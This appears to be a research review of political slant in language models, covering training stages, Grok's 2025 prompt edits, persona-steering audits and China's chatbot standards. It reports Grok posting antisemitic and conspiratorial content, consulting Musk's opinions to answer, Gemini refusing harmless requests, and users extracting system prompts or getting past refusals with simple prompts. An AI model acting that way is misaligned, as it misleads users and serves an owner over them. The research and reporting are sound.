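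Zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. These are the scores of the Chinese models when prompted in English:

| Model | Developer | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu AI | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

The three Western models moved the other way, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven companies' models shifted in the direction one would expect from their home country or region, with Yi as the exception. Apart from GLM, the base models scored between −0.73 and −0.15, which Bladon and Bent call near-neutral, although −0.73 means odds of two to one against China. They set GLM's base model aside because it behaved so differently from the others that they thought it may already have been trained on instructions.

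Seven models are too few to establish a pattern. If each were equally likely to shift either way, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur one time in eight. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives a stronger result (p = 0.032), but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. A model can also shift away from China without favouring its developer's own country. In English, the aligned Mistral model disfavoured France, where its developer is based, with a score of −1.46.

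Mistral's score on France rose to +0.45 with French prompts, the study's most striking effect of prompt language. The comparison is shaky because the model gave the answers A and B a combined probability of only 9 percent in English, against 60 percent in French. For its base version, the English figure was 0.04 percent. Chinese prompts made five of the seven aligned models more favourable to China, by 0.25 to 2.64, and made Qwen and Baichuan less so. All seven base models also became more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese, and the aligned models' average shift was not significantly larger. Some of the language effect therefore probably comes from pretraining, since Chinese and English texts about a border dispute differ.

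Qwen's preference for China persisted in several checks. A system prompt telling it to be neutral only reduced its score on the "more justifiably" question from 3.09 to 1.37. When Bladon and Bent let the models explain their reasoning before choosing, Qwen's score fell to +0.84, and its final choices favoured China hardly more often than the other country. The forced choice had revealed a real tendency but exaggerated how strong it would be in the answers a user reads.

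### Partisan structure in Llama

Tam looked inside Llama 3.1 8B as well as at its answers, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. From these, Tam found the direction in the aligned model's internal state that best separates Republicans from Democrats. The partisan score of a prompt is

s = h · w

where h is the model's internal state after reading the prompt and w is that direction. Across the 84 unfinished sentences, the base model's scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253, while the aligned model's ran only from −0.011 to 0.388. Tam calls this compression. The direction comes from the aligned model, so the base model's scores don't place it on the left or right, and some of their spread may have nothing to do with party politics.

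Tam got better evidence by altering the models' internal states. Tam pushed both the base and aligned models along a direction associated with attacks on Biden and asked them to continue "DEI programs in the federal government are". The base model answered "a joke", but the aligned model described what the programs are designed to do. When Tam pushed them along a direction linked to progressive advocacy, the base model praised the programs and the aligned model again stayed neutral.

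Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to the text the model writes. The connection is not completely cut, since in earlier work, pushing the aligned model along the whole partisan direction made it reverse its stance and invent political authorities. These findings come from one small model, and another company's training could work differently.

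The two studies measured different things, so both findings can be true. Bladon and Bent measured which side a model takes on average when it has to choose between countries, and found that alignment training usually made its preferences stronger. Tam measured how much a model's state and writing vary when it doesn't have to choose, and found that alignment training made political differences between prompts smaller. Suppose a base model writes half its articles about a border dispute like a Chinese state newspaper and half like an American one. Its average preference is zero, although it has learned both positions thoroughly. Alignment training could teach it to describe both sides when it writes freely, but also make it favour China when it has to choose.

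Both results fit the proposal by Marks and colleagues that alignment training selects and refines one character from many. They would conflict only if pretraining contributed nothing. Bladon and Bent's title, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, implies this, but in their discussion they accept that alignment training may just make an existing preference visible to their test. Applying Tam's method to both versions of Qwen could show whether the base model already has an internal preference for China that it doesn't express.

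### Evidence for an earlier origin

Other research suggests that pretraining plays a larger role. Ceron and colleagues asked the Olmo 3 models about 239 policy statements from European voting guides, using many wordings of each. The base model already leaned the same way as the aligned versions on welfare, migration and the other policy areas, though less strongly. Its positions correlated at 0.92 with those in its pretraining text.

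That correlation is based on only eight policy areas. Different companies' pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's views could match a dataset it was never trained on. The alignment training data was more one-sided than the pretraining data. Ceron and colleagues found 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Olmo 3's example answers, and 4.46 in its preference data. Their results suggest that pretraining sets the direction of a model's slant and alignment training strengthens it, but they did not test whether changing the data would change the model's views.

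*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between an earlier OLMo model's views on 32 Supreme Court cases and its alignment data. This is weak evidence against alignment training as the source of slant, because one dataset had relevant documents for only 15 of the cases and the other for only 10.

Later training seems to change social stereotypes less than it changes political positions. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. They compared the probabilities of paired sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. A small OLMo 2 model acquired its stereotypes in about the first 7 percent of pretraining, while it was learning basic language, and later stages changed them little. Yahia and colleagues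 think that models pick up stereotypes from words that often occur together. A position on the minimum wage depends less on such pairings, which may explain the difference. The method may also matter, because a base model can assign probabilities to two sentences without having to answer a question.

### Makers' ideology and national law

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models, all of them finished. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then asked the same model how the writer of each description seemed to feel about the person. Users might well ask for such descriptions, so the method avoids the artificial choices of a questionnaire. The study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026 (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their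 creators*).

American models prompted in English responded more favourably to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese responded more favourably to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Models from different regions also differed when Buyl and colleagues averaged over languages, which suggests that developers' choices matter as well as the language of the text. Among American models, the responses of Google's Gemini were the most favourable to figures associated with progressive causes, and those of xAI's Grok favoured figures associated with national sovereignty.

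The title of Buyl and colleagues' paper claims more than their study can support. They did not set out to identify causes, and they compared models by company and country without measuring what anyone at those companies believed. They also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok more than Gemini. This fits poorly with the idea that models copy their makers' politics, because xAI advertises Grok as an alternative to its rivals.

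Legal restrictions on what Chinese developers may let their models say do not seem to fully explain those models' slant. Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu AI and 01.AI all answer to the same government, yet their models differ in slant. Bladon and Bent also left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where legal pressure should be strongest. Qwen favoured China just as much in disputes over trade and airspace as in those over sovereignty and other sensitive matters. It even favoured Zhaodong, an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name that no law protects, over one called Bretherland. If legal pressure started this preference, training spread it far beyond what the law requires.

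### Raters and example answers

Raters' opinions could also produce a slant, since training can turn a 60/40 split among raters into a much larger one in the model's answers. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements about the same topics. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. This fits the idea that raters prefer left-leaning answers, but the preference data for one of the models came largely from AI feedback.

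In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' answers changed during training. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on public datasets and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

The example answers had the largest effect, often very early in training. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers or refuse. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of tasks and answers that a language model generated, raised the share of answers supporting immigration by 15 points and barely changed the share of neutral answers. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to have views on immigration.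 About two thirds of Alpaca's answers supported the topic in question, whatever it was, so the model may have learned to be agreeable and applied this to politics.

Preference data then changed the models' stances much less, although one training method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. In the two public datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used, the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same position and differed in length or tone. When the researchers built pairs of answers with opposite positions and marked the supportive answer as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points.

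Raters can therefore change a model's politics if the answers they compare differ politically. In these open models, the source of the example answers mattered more. Commercial companies keep their preference data private, and it may contain many more pairs of politically different answers.

### Safety rules

A safety rule that doesn't mention politics can still give a model a political slant. Suppose graders reject answers that demean immigrants. Hostile language is more common in arguments for restricting immigration than in arguments for expanding it, so the model might learn to avoid even polite arguments for restriction.

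Luca Rettenberger, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, offers a similar explanation in *Identifying Political Bias in AI* (Communications of the ACM). His team gave five open models a German voting quiz and found that they agreed more with left-wing parties. Rettenberger had expected this because, in his view, developers train models to be uncontroversial and right-leaning views are often more contentious. This explanation is plausible, but the quiz did not test it.

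*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct's preference for harmless options did not increase after training on example answers but rose sharply after training on preference data. A sister model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same stages without this change. Its preference data compared the quality of reasoning, while the first model's compared chat answers. The difference seems to come from the content of the comparisons rather than the training method.

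A political test of these two models would show whether the cautious one also leans further left. Ceron and colleagues found that a smaller Olmo 3 model already held left-leaning positions before preference training, so training it on preferences for harmless answers could have strengthened the lean but not started it.

### The argument that a left lean is inevitable

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. On this view, researchers who call the lean a defect are arguing against alignment.

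Hagendorff starts with how developers train models to avoid hate speech and exclusion and to counteract prejudice. Research in moral psychology describes liberals as caring mainly about harm and fairness, and conservatives as also valuing loyalty, authority and sanctity. Developers build harm and fairness into their models and leave out the other three values, so the models' answers favour progressive morality. Hagendorff also cites studies that associate left-led governments with less inequality and better public health.

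Conservatives can value harm avoidance without accepting that it favours the left. Opponents of abortion think it harms a child, and supporters of long prison sentences want to protect future victims. Training a model to be harmless favours the left on these subjects only if the developer has already adopted the left's view of who gets hurt. Judging governments by inequality also assumes a political view, because someone who cares more about economic freedom would choose another measure. Developers can also include conservative values in training. One of the traits Anthropic uses to train Claude is respect for traditional values as well as progressive ones.

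Hagendorff concedes that a "right-wing alignment" might emphasise community, authority and sacredness, but says current work on alignment doesn't consider these values. The lean therefore results from which values developers have chosen to include, and they could choose differently.

The second step, about honesty, is more persuasive. A truthful model will contradict people who deny climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines, and Hagendorff cites evidence that both kinds of denial are more common on the far right. A model that gave denial the same weight as the scientific evidence would look more neutral but be less accurate. But many political disputes are about values, such as how to weigh a fetus against a pregnant woman's freedom, or how much tax a rich person ought to pay. And on rent control, the evidence mostly goes against the left's position.

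Existing models are also evidence against the claim that slant is inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in nearly all its answers in the Washington Post's test, and it would be hard to argue that Google gave up harmlessness to achieve this. Hagendorff could call some of these answers false balance, but that objection doesn't work for questions such as the death penalty.

### Training for truth

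Fulay and colleagues tested the honesty step more directly. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using three existing collections of facts and one they generated with language models. The facts concerned science, people and places, and everyday matters. They removed the little political content they found, at most about 2 percent of any collection. They started from base models of three sizes, for 12 combinations of model and dataset. They then used the trained reward models to score the same political statements as before.

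In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements received higher average scores, and larger models usually leaned further left. This training used no rater preferences, political or otherwise, so raters' opinions can't be the only source of a left lean in reward models.

Hagendorff cites the experiment and suggests that truthful models lean left because they accept the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate. The results by topic fit this explanation poorly. The left lean was strongest on labour unions, yet a collection of basic facts doesn't imply that unions are good. The models also preferred right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty, which would be odd if truthfulness itself led to left-wing views.

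Fulay and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned a stylistic pattern, such as false statements and right-leaning ones both containing more words like "not". A simple model based only on short sequences of words showed a similar lean on the generated facts, so style may explain that result, but not the other three. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones sound more plausible. The experiment covers only reward models, not the answers a chatbot would give after training with them.

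Fulay and colleagues do not determine the cause. One possibility, which Communications of the ACM also reports, is that the models already associate truth with certain political positions and that training on facts strengthens the association. Pretraining text could create such a link if, for instance, carefully sourced articles more often came from left-leaning writers. The lean would then originate in pretraining but become visible only during alignment training, so anyone comparing base and aligned models would attribute it to the wrong stage.

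### Intended slant and side effects

Most of these explanations don't require anyone to want a political result. Dataset builders who wanted obedient models also changed the models' views on immigration, and Fulay and colleagues found that training on trivia produced a political lean. Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell whether a company wanted its model to favour a country or caused this while training for something else. The match between a model's slant and its maker's nationality is suspicious, but staff who share a country's assumptions could produce it without intending to.

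A developer could test whether the political material in its alignment data causes a model's slant by removing every political example and instruction and training the model again. If the slant remained, it would come from pretraining or be a side effect of the other alignment data. If it disappeared, the political material caused it, though the developer might have meant that material to make the model balanced. Outsiders can run this test only on open models such as Olmo, whose training data is public.

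Whether a slant is intentional also depends on what a company does after finding it. Meta, for instance, set out to correct a left lean with Llama 4. Another company could measure the same lean, decide that it reflects honesty or decency, and choose to keep it, even though it began as an accident.

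## Changes ordered by company owners and managers

A company can change its model's political answers by training it again or by much faster methods. In 2025 a user asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it replied "misinformation and disinformation". Musk disliked the answer and promised to fix it by morning. New England Public Media (2025) reports that Grok's answer then changed to "low fertility rates", which matches Musk's views.

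### Prompts, filters and retraining

An engineer can change a system prompt by editing a few sentences. A company could use the prompt to tell its model to distrust business groups' estimates of job losses. The model would apply this instruction when discussing the minimum wage, but perhaps also when discussing tariffs, which the company may not have had in mind.

Prompt rewriting changes the user's request before the model receives it. Software might turn "Should the minimum wage be raised?" into a request for the main arguments on both sides. An output filter checks the model's answer and can block it or replace it with a canned message. A company can also decide which websites its chatbot searches.

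| Method | Time to take effect | What outsiders can see | How to undo it | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes to hours | The text, if the company publishes it or users extract it | Restore the old text | Can name a topic, but often affects others |
| Prompt rewriting | Minutes to hours | Usually only odd results | Switch off the rule | Poor when the right answer depends on context |
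| Output filter | Minutes to hours | Canned messages or answers that break off | Switch off the filter | Good for blocking a subject, poor for correcting a slant |
| Retraining | Days to months | Different answers, with no text to inspect | Restore the old weights | Can change habits across many subjects, with side effects |

Retraining suits an owner who wants a lasting change. New weights affect everyone who uses them, including businesses that use the model through the API and don't get the system prompt from the company's own app. Retraining can also have large side effects. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary training data changed the views models expressed on immigration.

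### Grok from February to July 2025

In February 2025, users found that xAI had instructed Grok 3 to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed an xAI employee hired from OpenAI who, he said, had edited the prompt without asking anyone and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

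The instruction had worked poorly. In an archived conversation, Grok's answer mentioned it but still called Musk "a notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. After xAI removed the instruction, Euronews (2025) found that Grok answered "Elon Musk". The change was clearly a prompt edit, since the wording is public and xAI admitted it, but the only public evidence that the employee acted alone is xAI's own statement.

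For several hours on 14 May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. Musk, who was born there, had made similar claims. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok had often contradicted him before, including on immigration and transgender issues. xAI again blamed an employee for changing the system prompt without permission. It then began publishing its prompts but did not release the wording of this edit.

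In June, a user complained about Grok's statement that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier. Musk said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the weekend of 5 July, xAI changed Grok's prompt, instructing it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Lucas Hansen, an outside expert, attributed the shift to the new prompt.

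On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction the same day. In its apology, xAI instead blamed an update to code upstream of the bot. The update had been active for 16 hours and was, in a passage quoted by Wccftech, "independent of the underlying language model".

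xAI said it had tested the instructions experimentally and found three responsible passages. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes them. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human without repeating what the post had already said. A bot following these instructions would tend to answer an extremist in an extremist's voice.

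xAI's explanation is plausible, and more specific than OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, but nobody outside xAI can repeat the tests. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison notes that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, so anyone who relied on that history would have missed an instruction that xAI considered a main cause. Training may also have contributed, because the same three passages might have made another model merely rude.

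xAI released Grok 4 that week. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, noted that his stance could provide context, and answered "Israel". For another user, it looked up its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides.

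The system prompt Willison extracted did not mention Musk. He guessed that the model treated Musk's opinion as relevant because Musk owned xAI, and that probably nobody had intended this. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. AI News reports another suggestion, that the behaviour came from fine-tuning (a form of retraining) or from instructions inserted during the conversation. This is the 2025 Grok incident most likely to reflect training, but the evidence doesn't rule out hidden instructions.

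xAI still fixed it with a prompt. The new text, quoted by Willison (2025), began "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" and told Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of itself. If the cause was in the weights, the edit covered up the tendency without removing it. Businesses that used the model with their own prompts could still have encountered it.

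### The New York Times test

The New York Times tested how xAI's prompt edits affected Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They sent the questions through the API, adding the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.

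Grok was asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, it declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the 6 July prompt, it said the data suggested that the left was associated with more violent incidents. On 8 July it gave the number of genders as "potentially infinite", and on 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

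By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData (2025). xAI's prompts could therefore change Grok's politics overnight, but not always in the direction Musk wanted. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* notes a break in the rightward trend just after the antisemitic posts, when xAI made its first repairs.

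The Times also tested a business version that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which is strong evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant in the public version. The Decoder goes further and attributes the slant to deliberate editorial choices. Musk's complaints and the edits that followed support that claim for some answers, though presumably not for those that moved left.

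If xAI changed Grok's weights as well as its prompts that summer, the test would not exactly reproduce what users saw, because it would have combined an old prompt with a newer model. Musk announced in June that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and retrain on the result, but outsiders cannot tell how much of this plan the company carried out.

### Grok's election recommendations

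In November 2025 the conservative site PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok recommended Democrats when given sample ballots. The site's trial was informal, and a much larger test a year later gave nearly the opposite result.

On 21 October 2026, the research group Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races. The researchers used the API with web search on, demanded a single name and asked about each race three times. *AI也有政黨傾向* (林, 2026) reports the counts from Convovo's public data.

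| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

GPT chose Democrats in 75 percent of all its answers, and Grok chose Republicans in 66 percent. News reports gave figures of 97 and 92 percent, which leave out refusals and other candidates. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people normally use ChatGPT. Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, who worked on the study, said simple prompts had got around the apps' refusals and produced similar recommendations.

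Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) describes a test of GPT and Grok on 30 races without web search. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them, while Grok refused 27 times and chose a Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's choices come largely from its weights, while Grok's depend mostly on its search terms and sources. With search on, 39 percent of Grok's answers cited a conservative Christian voting guide and 23 percent cited the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group.

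A company could change Grok's recommendations by changing how the model searches, without altering its weights or adding political instructions, but the effect would be hard to predict. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources five models used when voters asked about Senate races, and found that Grok relied heavily on the New York Times. In Japan, giving a model access to posts on X increased its left-leaning recommendations, according to Stanford APARC.

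Convovo also found that a request to Grok's API carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove. These could contain several paragraphs of political instructions, but they could equally be routine descriptions of Grok's tools. The study does not show whether anyone at xAI chose the search pattern for political reasons. Musk had given more than $445 million to support Republican candidates, which gives him a motive but is not evidence that he ordered the pattern.

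### Google's images and Meta's rebalancing

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and got some that showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. The chatbot also changed the race of America's founders. Within days, Google stopped it from generating images of people. The company began restoring the feature in August, starting with paying customers.

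Image generators trained on pictures from the web tend to draw a doctor as a white man, although doctors can be of any race or sex. Google had been trying to correct this. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

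Users who got Gemini to reveal hidden instructions reported that it was adding ethnicities and genders to their requests. If they were right, Gemini was rewriting prompts, but Raghavan did not say in his explanation how much of the problem came from that and how much from training. Conservatives saw the pictures as proof of the company's ideology, while Google called them a mistake. Both can be partly right, because Google chose to promote diversity but had no reason to want pictures of Black Nazis.

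With Llama 4 in 2025, Meta set out to correct a left lean in its model. It said leading models leaned left because of the kind of training data available on the internet. Besides the drop in refusals, Meta reported that Llama 4's refusals were uneven between the two sides on less than 1 percent of debated questions. It also said the model showed a strong political lean about half as often as Llama 3.3, at a rate comparable to Grok's.

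Meta did not publish the questions or explain what it had changed in training, so outsiders could not check the improvement. Llama 4 came last in Anthropic's test of even-handedness, though that result depended partly on strict grading. A failed attempt to rebalance text may show up only across hundreds of answers, unlike Google's error, which was obvious from a single picture.

In August 2025, Meta settled a lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who alleged that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. As part of the settlement, he began advising the company on political bias. His supporters could say that he had found a serious error and was well placed to spot others. A progressive could reply that an adviser from one side will mostly notice bias against that side, a risk shared by xAI's list of "woke" faults for its raters.

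### How far a system prompt can move a model

Other companies' models can be steered about as far as Grok. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models a 70-item political quiz. Each model took the quiz ten times without political instructions and ten times under each of 12 system prompts that gave it a persona, such as a revolutionary economic leftist or a hardline social authoritarian. This produced 63,700 answers.

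The researchers placed each set of answers on an economic and a social scale, both running from 0 to 100, and measured how far the personas moved the model:

D = average of √((e − e₀)² + (s − s₀)²)

Here e and s are the model's economic and social positions under a persona, and e₀ and s₀ are its positions without one. The average covers all 12 personas. A persona that moves a model 30 points on one scale and 40 on the other contributes 50.

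D ranged from 24.0 for DeepSeek to 33.3 for Kimi K2, with Grok 4.3 at 28.8, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 29.2 and GPT-5 at 31.4. The persona accounted for 88 percent of the variation on the economic scale and 93 percent on the social one, while the model accounted for less than 3 percent. The persona's shares are high partly because Bućan and colleagues, as they acknowledge, wrote personas that span the political spectrum. But if some models had strongly resisted the personas, the model would have accounted for more of the variation.

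The hardline right-wing economic persona moved the models 52 points, compared with 38 for its left-wing counterpart. Nearly all of the models started on the left, so they had further to move to the right, and they still ended slightly closer to the left-wing target than to the right-wing one. The larger shift therefore doesn't mean that the models adopt right-wing positions more readily.

The personas also changed the models' views on topics that were not in the persona descriptions. In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues wrote four personas that covered only the economy and the power of government. Each model's position on tradition and progress still varied by 32 to 62 points across the four, and the authoritarian right-wing persona put all seven models on the traditional side. An owner who wanted a chatbot to favour free markets and a strong state might therefore also get one that disapproves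 of social change. Some of this effect may come from the quiz, because its items can count towards more than one scale.

Stronger instructions did not always have a stronger effect. Five of the seven models moved less far left on economics under the radical persona than under a milder one. Bućan and colleagues note that a company can shift a model's starting point with a prompt, but would need to retrain the model or alter its internal state to remove this kind of limit on how far prompts can move it.

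The audit probably overstates the effect of a typical prompt edit. The models had to pick one of five labels, and Röttger and colleagues showed that this format can produce positions a model doesn't take in free text. The personas were also far more explicit than xAI's line about media bias, which moved some of Grok's answers the wrong way.

### Editorial lines and disclosure

Newspaper owners openly choose a political line. In February 2025, Jeff Bezos announced that the opinion pages of the Washington Post, which he owns, would defend personal liberties and free markets. Many readers who objected cancelled their subscriptions. A defender of Musk can argue that he has the same right, and that a conservative chatbot adds variety to a market where most models lean left. If no model can be fully neutral, as Fisher and colleagues argue, then every company already has a political line, and it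 is more honest for an owner to admit this than to claim neutrality.

This argument is strongest for an openly conservative product like Gab's Arya and weaker for Grok, because xAI describes Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". Some critics object to the political line itself. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) treats Grok's searches for Musk's opinions as evidence that he uses the platform to spread his own politics.

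General assistants also differ from newspapers, which print their editorials on a labelled page where everyone can read and criticise the same text. A chatbot answers in private, and someone who asks about a tax form may get an opinion on taxation in the same reply. If the owner changes an instruction overnight, users have no earlier edition to compare with the new answers.

Competition may not solve this. Brookings rejects the remedy of building rival models that are "less woke". According to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats, Republicans and independents all seem to prefer less slanted answers. Many people may accept an owner's political views in a model only when they share them. In December 2026, Vice President JD Vance accused AI developers of pushing their politics on users, and Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, objected that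 Vance seemed to exempt Musk.

An owner could keep an editorial position and still disclose it. Babuschkin defended disclosure in February 2025, writing that users "should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". Five months later, xAI's published prompts lacked a line that the company blamed for the antisemitic posts. Published prompts also show nothing about retraining and very little about which websites a chatbot relies on.

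Bućan and colleagues want companies to disclose a model's default political position and how far instructions can shift it. Tests of both would capture the combined effect of prompts and training, but a company would have to repeat them after every significant change. Few users would read the results, so an owner who has chosen a political line would also need to disclose it in the chatbot itself, where someone asking about a candidate would see it.

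## State requirements in China

In China, the state sets some of the requirements for how every chatbot that serves the public should behave, and companies have to test their models against those requirements before release. An American company that dislikes its chatbot's political answers can choose whether to change them.

### From regulation to test

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The article also bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with obscenity, advocacy of terrorism, and "fake and harmful information". Under Article 14, a provider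 that finds illegal content must stop it, report it to the authorities and correct the model through measures such as retraining, which the regulation calls "model optimization training".

Engineers need to know which answers harm the nation's image before they can train a model to avoid them. China's technical committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, made the rule testable in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, kept the main thresholds and came into force on 1 November 2025. Both documents list 31 risks, including eight under core socialist values and nine under discrimination. The others are commercial wrongs, violations of individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

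| Test | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
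| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refusals |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refusals |

The 90 percent threshold applies to the model's raw output. Without that condition, a developer could leave the model unchanged and rely on software that deletes forbidden answers. The standard suggests using the question bank to optimise the model and then testing it again, or fine-tuning the model on examples that people have labelled for safety. The labellers need training in the relevant laws, and a second person must approve every safety label.

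To pass, a model has to answer many political questions. The bank of questions it should answer must cover China's political system, image, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs" (people the state honours for dying for the country), among other subjects. The model may refuse at most 15 of the 300 questions sampled from this bank, and must refuse at least 285 of the 300 sampled from the bank of questions it should refuse. A model that refused every question mentioning the Communist Party would probably fail. Repeating official wording is the safest way to answer without saying anything the state objects to. This may explain why Chinese models often recite slogans instead of declining.

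Companies write their own question banks, so a model may score well partly because it has learned the questions, although the standard calls for monthly updates. The 90 percent threshold applies to all 31 risks combined. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 for each of the eight risks under core socialist values, or 400 in total. A random sample of 1,000 would then contain about 200 of these, and a model could fail half of them and still pass if it made no other mistakes. The separate refusal test makes this harder to exploit.

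### Filing and enforcement

A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must go through a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Under the rules TC260 published in 2024, the company can assess itself or hire an outside agency. It marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable and attaches its evidence. For a self-assessment, the company's legal representative and the people responsible for safety and for legal compliance sign the report. TC260 also required companies that build on another developer's model to choose one already filed with the authorities, which gives model developers a reason to comply even if they don't run a chatbot.

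Official figures cited in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) show that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had done so, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an experiment by the Slovak research institute CEIAS. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also audits models after release. In a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

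The national standard's first full year in force was 2026. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, which sets some of the penalties for breaking the Interim Measures, took effect that January and raised the maximum fines for some violations. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, which translated the standard from the Standardization Administration of China, doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts while companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

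### The government's reasons

The Chinese central government says it aims to promote the healthy development of generative AI and to protect national security, the public interest and the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. It promises to emphasise development and security equally and calls its supervision "tolerant and cautious". The national standard adds that generative AI has created many new risks and that China urgently needs a safety baseline.

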